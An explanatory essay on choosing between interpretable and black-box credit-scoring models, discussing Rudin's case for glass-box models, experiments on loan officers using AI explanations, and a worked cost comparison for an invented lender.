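Most supervisors let a lender choose between a glass-box model and a black box with explanations, so the lender has to decide which suits each product. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for the glass box. Its argument is convincing when a glass-box model is just as accurate, but less useful to a lender whose black box predicts better.

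### Rudin's five premises

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful and the data is properly prepared. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to significant improvements because it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about it. The results on ordinary credit tables fit her claim about accuracy fairly well if the glass box is an additive model, but raw transaction data fits it less well.

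Rudin's second premise is that explanations are unfaithful to the black box. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and even one that nearly always matches may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may have used only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

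This reasoning applies to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's, but not to every statement about a black box. "Without the missed payments, your estimated risk would have been 10%" is exactly true of the hypothetical lender's boosted trees, although it reproduces almost none of their behavior. Exact Shapley values are also correct calculations, although they are easy to misread.

Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. Software can highlight the parts of a photograph that an image classifier used, but the highlights may be nearly the same for the label "husky" as for "flute". A refusal letter that lists only "share of card limits used" is just as incomplete. But a US lender may send the same letter even if it uses a scorecard.

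The fourth premise is about facts the model doesn't have. The seriousness of the current crime is not an input to COMPAS, so a judge has to allow for it separately, and some judges may not know that. In lending, the problem is smaller when the missing fact corrects an existing input. If one of the applicant's missed payments was a bank's error, the additive model's estimate falls from 26.9% to 19.8%, and rerunning the boosted trees lowers their estimate from 24% to 19%. The problem is larger when the fact is new, such as a signed contract for a better job. With the additive model, the officer can see that employment is not an input and that counting the contract would not double-count anything.

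Finally, Rudin argues that complicated models are more prone to data errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 10% for a model with ten inputs. This is an argument for fewer inputs rather than for readable models, since a lender can train boosted trees on ten inputs or build a readable scorecard with 130.

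### Trade secrets, gaming and missed signals

Rudin considers trade secrets the hardest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could read the model. She reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county, but nobody has an obvious way to make money from it. She suggests paying developers a lump sum to release such models. The problem is more serious for companies that sell credit scores than for a bank, which earns its money from loans and can use a glass-box model internally without publishing it.

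Another objection is that applicants will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy. Paying down a card probably meets that test. But if people who apply in the morning default less often, applicants who learn this will all apply in the morning, and the time of application will stop predicting default. A lender that publishes its model would have to give up inputs like this one, and possibly some accuracy. That may be worthwhile, since few customers would accept the time of day as a reason for refusal.

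Rudin argues that a transparent model, if its builder gives it the right form, might find the subtle signals that some lenders believe only a black box can find. She admits that building one takes expertise and computing time, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Her argument is therefore weakest for small lenders, and for fraud detection, where the pattern may change before anyone has built an input for it.

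The strongest reason to use a more accurate model is that a less accurate one refuses more people who would have repaid. Rudin's main proposal avoids this problem, because it would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In neither proposal does Rudin say how much accuracy a lender should give up when the interpretable model is less accurate.

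### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first three, each participant was given a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its coefficients and prediction or only its prediction. For nearly all the apartments, everyone got the same prediction.

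People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its coefficients, although following the model would have made them more accurate. One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

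The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning but almost disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. A lender can easily flag unusual applications and ask officers for their own view before they see the model.

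These participants were not professionals, and the task involved apartment prices, not loans. But in Belton and colleagues' credit experiment, showing people the exact rule also made them worse at challenging poor decisions. Simple comprehension doesn't seem to be the difficulty, since Lumadjeng and colleagues found that 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever of four formats people saw. A person can understand what a rule does and still not notice that it is wrong for a particular case.

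Readable models have a clearer advantage for validators, who look for faults in the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that their model overvalued extra bathrooms, and used this to design their unusual apartments. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Explanation software may give validators false confidence. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* describes a survey in which many data scientists trusted the output of such tools too much, especially when the tools were widely used.

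Experiments on black-box models with explanations have produced mixed results. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), people judging German credit applications were right 50% of the time alone and 55% to 76% of the time with AI help. Those given SHAP explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. SHAP also led to the least over-reliance on the AI in this task, but to the most on a second data set. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that the kind of AI assistance had no significant effect on accuracy in a loan task. The participants had little experience with such decisions.

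### Evidence from loan officers

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) gives the default rates. Before the company used AI, 12.8% of loans defaulted. The rate fell to 10.6% when officers saw about 70 facts per applicant, including shopping and phone use. It was 5.2% for the AI alone with the same facts, and 3.1% when officers saw both the facts and the AI's explanations. Explanations without the extra facts did not help officers improve on the AI.

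A low default rate can mean that officers refused more people. *The Power of Disagreement*, a related experiment by Lu, Zhang and Hongchang Wang, is more informative because it also counted correct approvals. Officers decided first, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided again. Their final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* found that showing the algorithm's reasons increased this benefit when officers had rich information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had little.

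Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the improvement came from a small number of cases. Officers did best when they overruled the algorithm because its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other, but disagreeing with it often made decisions worse. The teams refused fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. These experiments are good evidence that explanations of an algorithm can help professionals, but they don't show whether a glass-box model would have helped more, because the researchers did not compare the two.

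Officers can also make things worse. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender whose AI made every loan decision until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI refused so many applicants that the company brought officers back. They now receive the AI's recommendation, talk to the applicant for about half an hour and make the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

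On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers added more value when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help. They added less when they knew the borrower, when they were behind colleagues on approvals, and in the half-hour before dinner. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses the officers prevented by rejecting applicants.

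People may also have reasons to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked 2,512 participants recruited online (Recruiting News Network) to act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*). Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender. This difference almost vanished when the researcher removed the demographic information. A lender that wants officers to use explanations should therefore show them automatically and should not reward officers for repayment alone.

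Automating routine decisions can work better than any of this. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. People and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

### A procedure for choosing

A lender can make the choice in six steps:

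1. **List the audiences and duties.** The lender should write down who needs an explanation and what the law requires, remove any input that it could not name in a refusal letter, and decide now how large an improvement would justify a black box.
2. **Build the best glass-box model.** This usually means trying a carefully banded scorecard and an additive model with a few pair terms, and having loan staff check the curves.
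3. **Build a black-box challenger.** It should have the same inputs, training data and tuning effort as the glass box.
4. **Measure the gap on later borrowers.** The lender should compare defaults at the approval rate it plans to use, both overall and within large groups of borrowers.
5. **Test the explanations.** For a sample of refusals, the lender should repeat the calculation, alter the named inputs and count how many letters give a wrong main reason.
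6. **Decide and record why.** The record should include both models' results, the failed explanations, the person who approved the choice and the result that would reverse it. Retraining either model means repeating steps 4 and 5.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests a shortcut for the fifth step. If an additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data. If it can't, the lender should be wary of SHAP. So SHAP works best when the lender could have used the additive model instead, and is least reliable when the black box has the largest advantage in accuracy. Matching accuracy is only a rough guide, because two equally accurate models can treat the same applicant differently.

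### An invented lender with 100,000 applications

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A lender receives 100,000 applications a year and approves 80,000 with either model. The default rate is 3.0% with the glass box and 2.9% with the black box, and each default costs $5,000. With the black box, the lender therefore has 80 fewer defaults and saves $400,000 a year. Because it approves the same number of applications, it also lends to 80 more people who will repay.

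Suppose the glass box always gives the right main reason, but 5% of the black box's 20,000 refusal letters give a wrong one. That makes 1,000 wrong letters, so the black box breaks even if each one costs $400. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows which model is cheaper if a wrong letter costs $250:

| Assumption changed | Black box saves | Wrong letters | Break-even cost per letter | Cheaper at $250 |
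| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $400,000 | 1,000 | $400 | Black box |
| Black-box default rate is 2.5% | $2,000,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 | Black box |
| Black-box default rate is 2.98% | $80,000 | 1,000 | $80 | Glass box |
| Each default costs $1,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | $80 | Glass box |
| 1% of letters are wrong | $400,000 | 200 | $2,000 | Black box |
| 20% of letters are wrong | $400,000 | 4,000 | $100 | Glass box |
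| Black box costs $300,000 more to validate and run | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 | Glass box |

A lender's size matters only because some costs are fixed. With a tenth as many applications, the black box would save $40,000 and produce 100 wrong letters, so the break-even cost per wrong letter would still be $400. But if validating the black box cost an extra $100,000 a year, the small lender would lose money even if wrong letters cost nothing.

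A gap of 0.1 percentage points is also hard to measure. Suppose each model approves 4,000 people whom the other refuses, and 320 of the glass box's 4,000 default (8%), compared with 240 of the black box's (6%). In a test on a tenth of the applications, the lender would expect 32 defaults and 24, with a 95% range for the difference of about −6 to 22. Scaled up to a year, that range runs from the black box costing the lender $300,000 to saving it $1.1 million. A lender that already uses the glass box also has no repayment records for the people only the black box would approve, but it could lend to a small random sample of them to see how many default.

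A wrong letter might cost the lender an average of $50 in complaint handling, while an applicant who spends months fixing the wrong problem might lose $600. The black box is then cheaper for the lender, but more expensive once applicants' losses are included. That wider calculation should also include the benefit to the 80 extra good borrowers. If a loan is worth $2,000 to each of them, the break-even cost rises from $400 to $560.

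Regulation B requires accurate reasons, so a US lender can't knowingly send 1,000 wrong letters even if the savings cover the cost. If its tests find that 5% of the letters are wrong, it has to fix the explanations or use another model. The example is still useful for deciding whether the improvement is worth the effort of fixing them.

### Mixed designs

A lender can get some of a black box's benefit while leaving every decision, including refusals, to a model that people can read. The simplest way is to use the black box during development to find patterns that the glass box misses. Rudin accepts this use, and Gadzinski and Castello report that it significantly improved the accuracy of their short decision tree.

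A lender could also use the glass box to make decisions and the black box to check them. The invented lender's two models disagree on 8,000 applications a year, so an officer could review just those. At 15 minutes each and $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $120,000 and would have to prevent 24 of the 80 extra defaults to pay for themselves. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the reviews might not prevent that many, so the lender should try them on a sample first. It could also save money by reviewing only the largest disagreements.

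If an applicant passes the glass box and the officer refuses them only because they failed the black box, the black box's output is the real reason for the refusal, and the lender has to explain it. The officer should therefore refuse only on the basis of specific facts in the file, and the letter should state them. It is safer to use the black box mainly to give applicants who fail the glass box a second look. The invented applicant would not get one, because they fail the boosted trees too.

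Fraud screening is a natural use for a black box. It could check applications for signs of a stolen identity and send suspicious ones to an investigator, while the glass box makes the credit decision.

Any design that involves officers needs rules for overriding the model. Lu recommends specifying who may decide and when they may overrule the AI, then regularly checking the effect on wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The lender could require officers to record their own view before they see the model's, name the fact that justifies each override, and hand cases involving people they know to a colleague. After a year, it can compare the default rate on loans approved by override with the rate on similar loans the model approved. Wrong refusals are harder to check because refused loans have no repayment record.
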